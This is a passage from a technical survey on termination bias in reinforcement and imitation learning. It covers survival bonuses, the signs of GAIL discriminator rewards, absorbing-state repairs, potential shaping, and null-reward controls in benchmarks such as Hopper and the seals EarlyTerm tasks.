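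Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient algorithm, then enlarges small advantages by normalizing them. According to the ICLR Blog Track, PPO splits the agent's experience into small batches, subtracts the average advantage in each batch and divides by the standard deviation. The advantages then have a standard deviation of 1, whether it was 10 or 0.01 before. The policy can therefore move about as fast under a zero reward as under an informative one, though in an arbitrary direction, and the null score may differ from an untrained agent's score.

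Schaul and colleagues faced the same situation in their scaling method, which would have divided by zero before the agent had seen any reward, so they kept the divisor from falling below the network's initial noise level. The signals then fade as $V$ learns to predict zero, whereas PPO keeps enlarging the remaining noise, up to the limit set by any small constant in its denominator.

GRPO has no such network. It compares answers within a group, so a constant reward leaves the model unchanged. But a nearly constant reward can have a large effect. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, found that when rewards in a group are very similar, dividing by their tiny standard deviation greatly exaggerates the differences. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that with two answers per group, only the sign of the difference matters, so rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 have the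 same effect as rewards of 0 and 1.

Many algorithms also encourage exploration by favouring policies with high entropy, a measure of how random their actions are. PPO adds entropy to the objective for its policy update, separately from the reward. When the reward is zero, this term is the only steady influence on the policy, and it makes the actions more random in the states the agent visits. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also counts entropy as part of the reward on every step. The agent collects no entropy after the episode ends, so positive entropy acts as a survival bonus.

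Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, demonstrated this with a row of five positions. The agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 on every step, and can end the episode only by reaching the right end, so the best policy goes straight there. Choosing actions uniformly at random gives an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which at a weight of 0.2 earns about 0.14 per step, or 0.09 after the step penalty. SAC with this fixed weight hardly ever learned to finish. It succeeded when Yu and colleagues subtracted the running average of the entropy reward, or used entropy only in the policy update. In a version where reaching the right end didn't end the episode, all three variants learned the best behaviour.

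The effect also appeared on a less artificial task, in which a two-legged robot has to walk to a distant goal. The robot trained with SAC learned to do the splits and hold that position until the 1,600-step time limit. A researcher who gave SAC a zero reward in an environment with early endings would in effect be testing a survival bonus. The bias can also go the other way, because entropy can be negative when actions are continuous, and the agent then gains by ending the episode early.

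### The signs of the discriminator rewards

In adversarial imitation, the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward can supply the constant. From here on, $D$ is the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon's original version uses the opposite convention, so their $D$ is $1-D$ here. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) discuss three common formulas in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. All three increase with $D$, but they differ in sign.

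| Reward | At D = 0.1 | At D = 0.5 | At D = 0.9 | Termination bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Prolongs episodes |
| $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Shortens episodes |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Varies with $D$; tends to shorten episodes early in training |

Sources disagree about whether the third formula is neutral. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* says it is, and proves that if every expert action earned $+R$ and every other action $-R$, neither looping nor quitting early could beat the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues object that a discriminator can easily recognise an untrained agent, so most of the agent's actions have a $D$ below 0.5 and earn a negative reward. The agent therefore learns to end the episode before it learns to imitate the expert. The proof doesn't cover this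 stage because it assumes that the agent can already collect $+R$ by acting like the expert.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) reports results that fit this explanation. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose episodes all have the same length, GAIL had a normalised score of about 1.10 with each of the three formulas. On Walker2d, where an episode ends if the robot falls, GAIL scored 1.07 with $-\log(1-D)$ and about zero with the other two.

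But a positive reward did not guarantee a good score. On Walker2d, the reward $D$, which lies between 0 and 1, scored 1.08, while $e^D$, which lies between 1 and 2.72, scored only 0.24. Wang suspects that guaranteeing a reward of at least 1, even for behaviour unlike the expert's, harms learning at the start. A large survival bonus can make the difference in reward between good and bad movements comparatively small.

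### A three-state example

Kostrikov and colleagues gave a small example in which $-\log(1-D)$ makes an agent prefer a detour to the expert's path. There are two ordinary states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a goal $g$ that ends the episode. From $s_1$ the agent can only move to $s_2$, and from $s_2$ it can move to the goal or back to $s_1$. The expert goes $s_1 \to s_2 \to g$. The agent loops back once, following $s_1 \to s_2 \to s_1 \to s_2 \to g$.

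An ideal discriminator, trained on equal amounts of data from each, compares how often a move occurs in the two sets. If a move makes up a share $p_E$ of the expert's moves and $p_A$ of the agent's, then

$$D = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

| Move | Expert's share | Agent's share | D | Reward $-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1 \to s_2$ | 1/2 | 2/4 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| $s_2 \to s_1$ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
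| $s_2 \to g$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

Kostrikov and colleagues give the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477 because they used base-10 logarithms, but only the ratio matters for the argument. Write $r(s_1)$ for the reward for leaving $s_1$ and $r(s_2)$ for the reward for moving from $s_2$ to the goal. The returns of the two paths are

$$R_E = r(s_1) + \gamma r(s_2)$$

$$R_A = r(s_1) + \gamma \cdot 0 + \gamma^2 r(s_1) + \gamma^3 r(s_2)$$

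For the expert's path to win, $R_A$ must be less than $R_E$. Removing the first term from each side leaves $\gamma^2 r(s_1) < \gamma(1-\gamma^2)\,r(s_2)$, which means

$$r(s_1) < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\,r(s_2)$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the fraction is 0.0201, so $r(s_1)$ would have to be below 0.022, but it is 0.693, about 31 times that limit. The expert's path has a return of 1.78, the path with the loop has 2.44, and looping forever would have about 34.8.

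A lower discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards. The ratio $r(s_1)/r(s_2)$ is 0.631, so the two paths have equal returns when $\gamma^2 + 0.631\gamma - 1 = 0$, which gives $\gamma \approx 0.73$. The expert's path has the higher return only below that value. If the two rewards were equal, the threshold would be 0.618, which *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* derives for an idealised discriminator that gives every expert action the same reward and every other action zero. Researchers commonly use a discount factor around 0.99, well above both thresholds.

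Further training would not correct the problem in practice, because the reward for finishing rises extremely slowly as the agent loops more. It rises because more looping makes the final move a smaller share of the agent's moves, so the discriminator assigns that move a higher $D$. If the agent makes $k$ loops per episode, the final move makes up $1/(2k+2)$ of its moves, and the same calculation gives $r(s_2) = \log(k+2)$. The reward for leaving $s_1$ stays at 0.693. At $\gamma = 0.99$, finishing would become the better choice only at about $10^{15}$ loops per episode.

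The other two formulas avoid the loop here because both give the move from $s_2$ back to $s_1$, which the expert never makes, a reward of minus infinity. But $\log D$ can favor a quicker way out. Suppose the agent could also end the episode in failure directly from $s_1$. The expert's path has a return of about −1.09 under $\log D$, so an exit with a $D$ above 0.33 would have a higher return. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. If a demonstration takes ten steps and each has a $D$ of 0.5, its return is −6.6, and an agent would do better to take an immediate exit to which the discriminator assigns only a 0.2% probability of being the expert's.

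Kostrikov and colleagues tested how these biases affect Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and proposed correcting them by learning a reward for the absorbing state.

People can create the same loops when they supply the rewards themselves. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, examined data from 46 people who had trained agents with positive and negative feedback. Of these, 45 gave more positive reward than negative in total. If an agent can circle through states that earn an average of 0.5 per step, its discounted return from circling indefinitely is about 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which may be more than it could earn by finishing.

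To test this, Knox and Stone trained new MountainCar agents on reward models fitted to 19 people's feedback, using various discount factors. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of them did. However, the people had trained agents that considered only the immediate reward, and might have given different feedback to agents that planned ahead. Earlier researchers working with human rewards had mostly used discount factors of 0.9 or lower, which kept the problem small.

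### Adding a constant to a reward

Learned rewards rarely have the same value everywhere, but they often include an arbitrary added constant. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, is the only kind of addition that leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle that receives −1 per step and 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a forward move gives +2 and a backward move still gives −1. Going forward and back then gives a net reward of 1 each time, so the bicycle maximises its total reward by never reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every backward move turns the adjustment into potential-based shaping, and the loop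 again gives −2. In a 1998 experiment, an agent that was rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalised for moving away rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Potential shaping is safe because the terms cancel along a path:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because it doesn't choose its starting state. The other term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, approaches zero if the task never ends. In an episodic task, however, it depends on where and when the episode stops. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies this term as the reason shaping can change the best policy in episodic tasks. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode can end removes the term.

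A constant reward is a special case of shaping. If every state has the potential $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$, the shaping term is exactly $c$ on every step. Substituting this potential into the right-hand side above gives $c(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, the return of a constant reward. With no early endings, this return is the same for all policies, so the constant is harmless. With early endings, the safe version would set the potential of the absorbing state to zero, which changes the final step's reward from $c$ to $c/(1-\gamma)$. At $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the agent would receive 100 for its last step, which exactly offsets the rewards it gives up by finishing.

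Without that compensation, a small constant can reverse the best policy. Suppose the true reward is $R$ for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and zero otherwise, and a learned reward adds $c$ to every step. An agent one step from the goal can finish and receive $R + c$, or stay in the environment indefinitely and receive $c/(1-\gamma)$. Staying is better whenever

$$c > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,R$$

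At $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant reward just over 1% of the goal's reward is enough to make an agent avoid the goal. A learned reward can therefore match the true one almost perfectly from state to state and still produce this behavior.

Some training code shifts the reward automatically. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) centres its learned rewards on zero and rescales them, on the basis that neither step changes the best policy. Rescaling doesn't, but centring can when episodes can end early. In CartPole, centring would turn the standard +1 per step into zero and remove the reason to balance. It would also turn a constant null reward of either sign into zero, so researchers need to check which reward the agent receives after any such processing. Centring the advantages, as PPO usually does, keeps the survival bonus, because actions that keep the episode going still have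 higher advantages than actions that end it.

Preference learning can't determine the constant when all clips have the same length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests extending each finished episode with absorbing-state steps whose reward is fixed at zero. Comparing a clip that ends early with one that doesn't then provides evidence about whether a typical step is worth more or less than being finished.

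A constant can also affect learning without changing the best policy. Value networks usually start with outputs near zero. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) explains that a positive constant raises the true values above these estimates, so familiar actions soon look better than untried ones and the agent explores less. A negative constant has the opposite effect. Positive and negative constant rewards may therefore give different null scores even under a fixed horizon, where in theory every policy earns the same return.

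When a constant reward harms learning, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is early endings or reduced exploration. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent adjusted a genetic algorithm as it ran to help it find the solution quickly. Adding a constant of 1, 3 or 5 to the reward on every step always made the search slower, and on problems above size 50 the agent failed completely. A survival bonus would explain this, since the agent earned more reward by delaying the solution, but so would a lack of exploration. Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of steps would help separate these explanations, because the constant could then affect only exploration.

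## Experiments: imitation learning with an untrained or biased reward

In 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues trained an imitation learning agent that could not learn from the demonstrations. They used GAIL with the reward $-\log(1-D)$ but froze the discriminator at its initial weights. The discriminator output 0.5 for every state-action pair, so the agent received a reward of +0.69 on every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. It also beat behavioural cloning, which was trained on demonstrations.

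The win over behavioural cloning is less impressive than it sounds because Kostrikov and colleagues, like Ho and Ermon, kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make the task harder. They note that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when the demonstrations are complete. The comparison with the expert doesn't have this problem, but its meaning depends on Hopper's scoring rules.

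### What a score of 1,000 means on Hopper

The documentation page Gymnasium's *Hopper* gives the true reward for each step as

$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the robot's forward speed in metres per second and $a$ is the set of three joint torques, each between −1 and 1. The robot receives the 1 for being "healthy", which mainly means that its torso is above a height of 0.7 and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright. The episode ends when the robot stops being healthy, or after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time.

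The torque penalty can't exceed 0.003 per step, so a robot that stands still for the whole episode scores between 997 and 1,000. The agent trained with the frozen discriminator scored almost exactly this. It probably learned to stand still, because a constant positive reward encourages the agent to stay upright but not to move forward.

Other researchers have seen agents collect survival bonuses by standing still. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that the bonuses in Hopper and three similar tasks led its algorithm to policies that stood still for a thousand steps, even though the true reward also rewarded speed. Its remedy was to subtract the bonus during training. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that a two-legged walker stood still when the bonus was large and fell forward when it was removed.

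However, the score alone doesn't prove that the robot stood still. A robot that moved at 1 metre per second and fell after 500 steps would also score 1,000, and Kostrikov and colleagues didn't report episode lengths. Scoring the agent without the survival bonus would distinguish the two cases, because a robot standing still would get about zero.

Either way, the experiment sets a floor for Hopper. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) lists scores of 18 for a random policy and 2,798 for the expert. If the random policy is 0 and the expert is 1, standing still scores about 0.35. The floor is higher on Humanoid, where the bonus is 5 per step. Standing still there scores nearly 5,000, a little over half of the 9,115 the paper lists for the expert.

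GAIL learns from the demonstrations on Hopper. With the same reward formula and a trained discriminator, Wang measured a normalised score of 1.007, compared with 0.35 for the frozen discriminator, which uses no demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore supplied most of the performance. The 0.35 floor also depends on the reward formula, since under $\log D$ the same frozen network would give the robot an incentive to fall.

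### The absorbing-state repair

Kostrikov and colleagues traced the bias to the value of being finished, which standard code sets at zero whatever the demonstrations contain. Their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), learns that value instead:

1. Add one extra number, an indicator, to the description of every state. It is 0 in ordinary states. In the absorbing state it is 1 and every other entry is 0.
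2. Whenever an episode reaches a terminal state, in the demonstrations or in the agent's own experience, redirect its last step to the absorbing state. Then add one more step that leads from the absorbing state back to itself.
3. Train the discriminator on these extra steps along with the rest, so that it learns whether being finished is typical of the expert.
4. Use its output there as the reward $r_{\text{abs}}$ for each step spent in the absorbing state.

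If the final ordinary step earns $r_{\text{last}}$, the return from that step is then

$$G_{\text{last}} = r_{\text{last}} + (\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots)\, r_{\text{abs}} = r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{abs}}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the last term is 99 times $r_{\text{abs}}$, so a modest reward in the absorbing state can outweigh everything the agent would earn by continuing the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues found that using this closed formula made training unstable, so they trained the value network to estimate the total from the repeated step instead.

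The effect depends on the demonstrations. If the expert always finishes the task, the absorbing state appears in the expert's data and earns a high reward, which the agent collects sooner by finishing sooner. If a Hopper expert never falls, only the agent's data contain the absorbing state, so the discriminator learns to classify it as the agent's and falling earns a low reward.

To test the repair, Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a robot arm and three blocks on a table. In one task, the arm had to reach a given block as quickly as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets gave the demonstrations by steering the gripper with a hand controller. An agent trained on $-\log(1-D)$ without the repair failed completely, even with 600 full demonstrations. The survival bonus that had helped on Hopper hurt here because the arm earned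 more by not finishing. DAC learned the tasks quickly.

The team also tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method related to GAIL that uses $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as its reward. They ran it with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state, and concluded that it also needs this learned reward, because AIRL is biased towards short episodes early in training.

Orsini and colleagues provided much broader evidence. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks with randomly chosen settings, including whether to use the absorbing-state repair. In five of the tasks, episodes ended early if the robot fell or dropped a pen, so longer episodes went with better behaviour. On these five tasks, $-\log(1-D)$ performed much better than the other formulas without the repair, but its advantage disappeared when the repair was used. Orsini and colleagues inferred that the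 unrepaired agents had learned largely from the bias rather than from the expert. Because so many other settings varied, this result is unlikely to depend on one implementation. But the study only compares formulas with each other and includes no null score, so it doesn't show how much of any score comes from the bias.

### Neutral rewards and constant-reward scores

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara report scores on a set of small grid worlds for agents trained on constant rewards of +0.69 and −0.69, alongside scores for the imitation methods. They wanted to show that $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which they call neutral, works better than either one-sided formula.

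The experiments used five tasks. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal square, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and unlock a door. Episodes of these two tasks end early only on success, while episodes of the other three can also end early on failure. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only opening the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the blue door opens, and the agent succeeds only if it opened the red door first. DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. The table gives success rates over three training runs, with 20 test episodes for each.

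| Task | Constant +0.69 | Constant −0.69 | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | DAC | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | 0% | 38% | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| RedBlueDoors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| DistShift | 0% | 65% | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

The null scores affect how strong each result is as evidence of imitation. Three methods scored perfectly on Empty, but so did a constant penalty, so the task doesn't measure imitation. The neutral reward's 97% on DistShift is only 32 points above the better constant reward. Its 91% on RedBlueDoors is stronger evidence, because neither constant ever succeeded there. On GoToDoor, DAC did no better than an agent that opens a door at random, which would succeed 25% of the time.

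Jena and colleagues attribute DAC's weakness to its single absorbing state, which the agent enters whether it opens the red door or another one. The discriminator can still tell the final actions apart, but that affects only one step's reward, while the absorbing state contributes up to 99 times its own reward. The explanation is plausible, but the team tested its own version of DAC, which learned only from fresh experience, whereas the original reuses old experience. With only three training runs, the constant penalty's 38% on GoToDoor may also be chance variation around 25%.

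Wang's study of eight formulas on six robot tasks contradicts the claim that the neutral reward is the safer choice. The neutral reward scored about zero on Hopper and on Ant, a four-legged robot, as it had on Walker2d. The positive formula $-\log(1-D)$ scored between 1.0 and 1.1 on Hopper and Ant. Wang concluded that survival bias may be less common than researchers had thought, and the bias towards early endings more common.

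The choice of tasks can explain much of this disagreement. Wang's robots mostly fail by falling over, so a survival bonus helps them, whereas the grid worlds require the agent to finish. On Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length as on HalfCheetah, the formula again hardly mattered, and all eight formulas scored between 0.89 and 0.92. The learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, the neutral reward did poorly with PPO and very well with TD3, an algorithm that reuses old experience.

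In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) used the neutral reward for GAIL but left out the absorbing-state indicator, which they considered important mainly for tasks with a goal to reach. Their GAIL agent scored 13 on a version of Hopper where behavioural cloning scored 1,006. A robot that falls almost immediately would score about 13. But GAIL also did badly on HalfCheetah, so termination bias is probably not the whole explanation.

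Random expert distillation, another method in the same comparison, rewards the agent on a scale from 0 to 1 for state-action pairs that resemble the demonstrations. On Walker2D it scored 548, about the same as PPO trained on the true reward (536). On HalfCheetah it scored −1,373, against 1,299 for PPO. The method may have learned to walk from the demonstrations on Walker2D and failed on HalfCheetah, or its positive reward may simply have kept the walker upright. A null score from an agent trained on a constant +1 reward would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank point out that constant rewards can beat biased ones, but they don't report results for a constant reward.

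### A reward trained without demonstrations

The robot and grid-world experiments gave the agent a compact description of the state. In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, a write-up on a personal website, Amanda Dsouza (2022) looked for the same effect when the agent sees only images. The baseline was a version of GAIL that learns from observations, without a record of the expert's actions. Dsouza then removed the part of the discriminator's training that uses expert data, so the discriminator learned only to label the agent's observations as the agent's. With the formula $\log D$, this produced a negative reward that did not depend on expert data.

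The agent quickly learned the task with this degenerate reward in several mazes and simple three-dimensional worlds where success ended the episode, while the baseline failed. The reward did not work in a grid world with lava, where the quickest way to end an episode is to fail.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the earlier ones. It used only three seeds, and beating a baseline that learned nothing shows little, since the baseline may have been badly tuned. More importantly, the several ordinary constant rewards Dsouza tried did not reproduce the effect. Dsouza suggests that image inputs, tuning or the discount factor could be responsible. Another possibility is that the degenerate reward wasn't constant during training. A network trained to recognise the agent's past observations may give unfamiliar ones a smaller penalty, which would encourage exploration and help the agent find the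 exit. The reward would then help more than a constant penalty could, despite containing no information about the task.

### Does the repair go far enough?

According to the documentation of imitation, a library of reward learning algorithms, the absorbing-state repair removes the bias, but episode endings still reveal part of the task. After the repair, all algorithms can use this information equally well, whatever the sign of their reward formula.

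For example, suppose a repaired discriminator in Hopper learns only that the expert never enters the absorbing state, and nothing about how the expert moves. It then penalises falling, and an agent trained on it can avoid the penalty by standing still for 1,000 steps, which earns a third of the expert's score.

A discriminator frozen at 0.5 would not detect this, because it gives the absorbing state the same reward as any other state. All policies then have the same return, so the null score should be low. A stricter control would train the discriminator only on the absorbing-state indicator. Its score would measure how much an agent can achieve from episode endings alone.

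The library's maintainers recommend using only fixed-horizon environments to avoid the problem. By default, their code stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or preference comparison where episode lengths vary. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning, which learns from single steps without using information about when episodes end.

The argument for keeping endings is that many real tasks have them. Jena and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a room without hitting anything, since a collision could damage it beyond repair. A collision ends the attempt, and a method that can't use this fact leaves out part of the real task. A demonstration also shows when the expert finished, and copying that is a proper part of imitation. Dsouza points out that with fixed-length episodes, it is unclear what the agent should do after it reaches the goal.

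In two of Orsini and colleagues' tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a robot hand, the human demonstrators decided when to stop. The agent always ran for 200 steps, so it could not reproduce the endings of the demonstrations however well it had learned.

How serious the objection is depends on the experiment's purpose. Information from episode endings is useful to someone building a robot, and the repair lets a method use it whichever way the task ends. But someone comparing methods needs to know how much of the score came from the endings. The library's maintainers accept variable-length episodes where the ending rule is trivial and the task is complex, if researchers disclose the leak prominently. Readers could judge the size of the leak from a null score.

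### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have taken up this debate to varying degrees. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) still presents $-\log(1-D)$ as GAIL's reward and discusses its instability as $D$ approaches 1. *TAD* (2026), a method for training robot policies from a teacher's recorded behaviour, uses the neutral formula and cites Kostrikov and colleagues on reward bias.

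In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for better reward formulas. The language model combined and altered existing formulas, and the team kept those that trained agents to behave most like the expert. For robot tasks such as Hopper, they fixed all episodes at 1,000 steps. They didn't do this for MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, because fixing the episode length significantly reduced performance.

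One would expect that reduction if the endings had been helping the agents, although extra steps after a lost game could also disrupt learning. The search ran on one of these games, Space Invaders, so it may have favoured formulas whose sign suits the ending rule. The winning formula also beat the established ones on the fixed-length robot tasks, where the sign can't help in this way. Chirra and colleagues scaled the game scores between those of a random policy and the expert, so zero is not a null score.

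Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) come closer to a null reward control in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*. They trained a smaller policy to improve the performance of pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot model, on six simulated manipulation tasks. Their reward is the log ratio of an action's likelihood under a behavioural cloning policy to its likelihood under a uniform policy. When the simulator signals success, the agent enters an absorbing state. On the more complex tasks, the comparison agents received a reward of −1 on every step until they succeeded. One of these agents had the same network design, pretraining and initial data as the main method, so the two differed mainly in their reward.

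The learned reward did better, with success rates of at least 90% on five of the six tasks. But in this experiment a constant −1 is both the null reward and the true reward. It contains no information about which actions are good, yet because episodes end on success, it fully specifies the goal of finishing as soon as possible. The null score and the true-reward score are therefore the same number, and the null-adjusted share is undefined. The gap between the agents shows that the learned reward made a known goal easier to reach by giving guidance along the way. It can't show that the method inferred the goal from the demonstrations, because the simulator's success signal had already supplied it.

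## Test environments built to remove or expose the information in episode endings

Researchers can remove the information in an environment's episode endings instead of measuring it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from all their tasks, eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, so that people's comparisons would be the agent's only guidance about what to do.

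In the standard robot tasks, an episode may end when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues let the episode continue and changed the true reward to penalize falling instead. The agent never saw this penalty and had to infer from the comparisons that falling was bad. On Hopper, for example, they instructed human judges to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further to the right, and to break ties by the height of its central joint.

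The Atari games still restarted after the player lost, but the agent received no signal that a life or a game had ended, so it experienced one continuous episode. When a program stood in for the human judge, it treated the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong. Removing the endings also made it safe to rescale the learned rewards to an average of zero.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks, but they did less well on Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, agents trained on simulated comparisons reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons, and never matched an agent trained on the true reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in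 Breakout if the agent can detect the endings. With the endings left in, the preference-trained agents might have scored higher without learning more from the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues published no scores for that version, so it is unknown how much the endings would have raised scores in their tasks.

### A pair of tasks with opposite answers

Freire and colleagues took the reverse approach in DERAIL, a set of small diagnostic tasks, by building two environments in which the return depends only on when the episode ends. EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− have the same three states. From state 0 the agent always moves to state 1, and from there it can go back to state 0 or move to state 2. The episode ends when the agent reaches state 2 or after 10 steps. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to avoid state 2 in EarlyTerm+ and to reach it as soon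 as possible in EarlyTerm−.

The rules determine what each kind of behaviour earns. The numbers in brackets use Freire and colleagues' scale, where random actions score 0 and the best policy scores 1.

| Behaviour | Average steps | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first chance | 2 | 2 (−0.31) | −2 (1) |
| Acts at random | 3.9 | 3.9 (0) | −3.9 (0) |
| Never stops | 10 | 10 (1) | −10 (−3.27) |

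Freire and colleagues tested three public implementations of GAIL, with 15 random seeds each. The versions from the imitation library and from Stable Baselines, another open-source collection, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. Justin Fu's version did the opposite. Lack of data can't explain the failures, because each method received 500,000 steps of expert demonstration and trained for the same number of steps.

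Either task alone would have been misleading. On EarlyTerm+, for example, two of the implementations appear to work perfectly and the third appears to fail. The pair exposes the bias because a policy that ignores the demonstrations behaves the same way in both tasks. If it lasts $T$ steps on average, it earns $T$ in one and $-T$ in the other. Any null reward therefore has an expected total of zero, provided researchers use the same settings in both tasks. A method that uses the demonstrations correctly earns 10 and −2, for a total of 8. If researchers could choose a reward formula for each task, they could also reach 8 without learning anything from the expert.

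The results of the preference-based method in the same study varied from random to expert level between seeds. The implementation compared clips of equal length and ignored episode endings. Since every step in a task earns the same reward, all clips were tied, and the reward network kept its random initial values throughout training. In some runs, those values happened to produce the best behaviour. A researcher who ran only one seed could have reported a perfect score from what was in effect a null reward.

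Passing both tasks still requires only one bit of information from the demonstrations, but other DERAIL tasks test whether an algorithm can learn more than that. The Stable Baselines and imitation versions of GAIL tied on EarlyTerm+, but the Stable Baselines version scored significantly lower on four tasks with fixed-length episodes. In one of these, the agent has to find the centre of a grid while ignoring 20 meaningless numbers in its input.

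### Fixed-length versions of standard tasks

The EarlyTerm pair is now part of seals, a suite of environments for testing reward learning and imitation. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a second group of environments as "renovated" versions of popular benchmarks. These versions remove side channels, which are sources of information about the reward other than the human data, such as episode boundaries. They also include everything needed to calculate the reward in the agent's observations, since a method can't learn a reward that depends on information it never receives. Christiano and colleagues had dealt with a similar problem by dropping the robots' penalty for large torques, which human judges can't see in a video.

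The seals code can hide the end of an episode in two ways. It can put the agent in an absorbing state, where the agent keeps receiving the same observation and its actions have no effect, or it can restart the environment at once without telling the agent. Restarting wastes less time, but it doesn't suit MountainCar. If every step earns −1 and reaching the top only sends the car back to the start, all policies earn the same. An absorbing state with a reward of zero keeps the incentive to reach the top.

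A trace of the ending remains in both versions. In a fixed-length CartPole, for example, the agent's data might contain hundreds of copies of a frozen image of a tilted pole, while the expert's data might contain none. A discriminator would easily detect this difference, but it would have to learn from the demonstrations that the frozen state is bad. In the standard version, any positive constant reward gives the agent that information.

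This difference is why a method needs to learn only one bit, the sign of the reward, to solve the standard versions of CartPole and MountainCar. A method that picked the sign at random would solve CartPole about half the time. The maintainers of imitation infer that success on such tasks predicts very little about success on real ones, where episode endings are rarely so informative. Testing on both tasks helps for the same reason as testing on the EarlyTerm pair, because one rewards long episodes and the other short ones. Fixing the episode length makes the problem harder, since the method then has to learn which positions of the pole or the car are better.

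By default, the library blocks training adversarial and preference methods with variable-length episodes, but users can override this with the `allow_variable_horizon` setting. The maintainers accept its use for complex tasks with trivial endings, for studying the bias itself, and for checking that the code still runs. They won't tune their algorithms for variable-length tasks because they say better scores there "would not represent real progress". The block doesn't apply to behavioural cloning or DAgger, which both learn from individual steps. DAgger does this by asking the expert what to do in the states the agent visits.

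The maintainers' results show that adversarial imitation can work when episodes have a fixed length. The *Benchmark Summary* for imitation reports ten runs per method on each of five fixed-length robot tasks from seals, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. GAIL averaged 0.94, behavioural cloning 0.93 and AIRL 0.79. AIRL scored 0.92 on Hopper and 0.98 on Ant. The neutral formula on which AIRL is based scored about zero on both robots in Wang's experiments, where episodes could end early. The two studies used different code, but the contrast suggests that early endings, rather than a weakness in the formula, caused most of Wang's failures.

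The summary includes no null scores. Low ones would have helped to confirm that the renovation worked.

### Visible scores and narrow starting states

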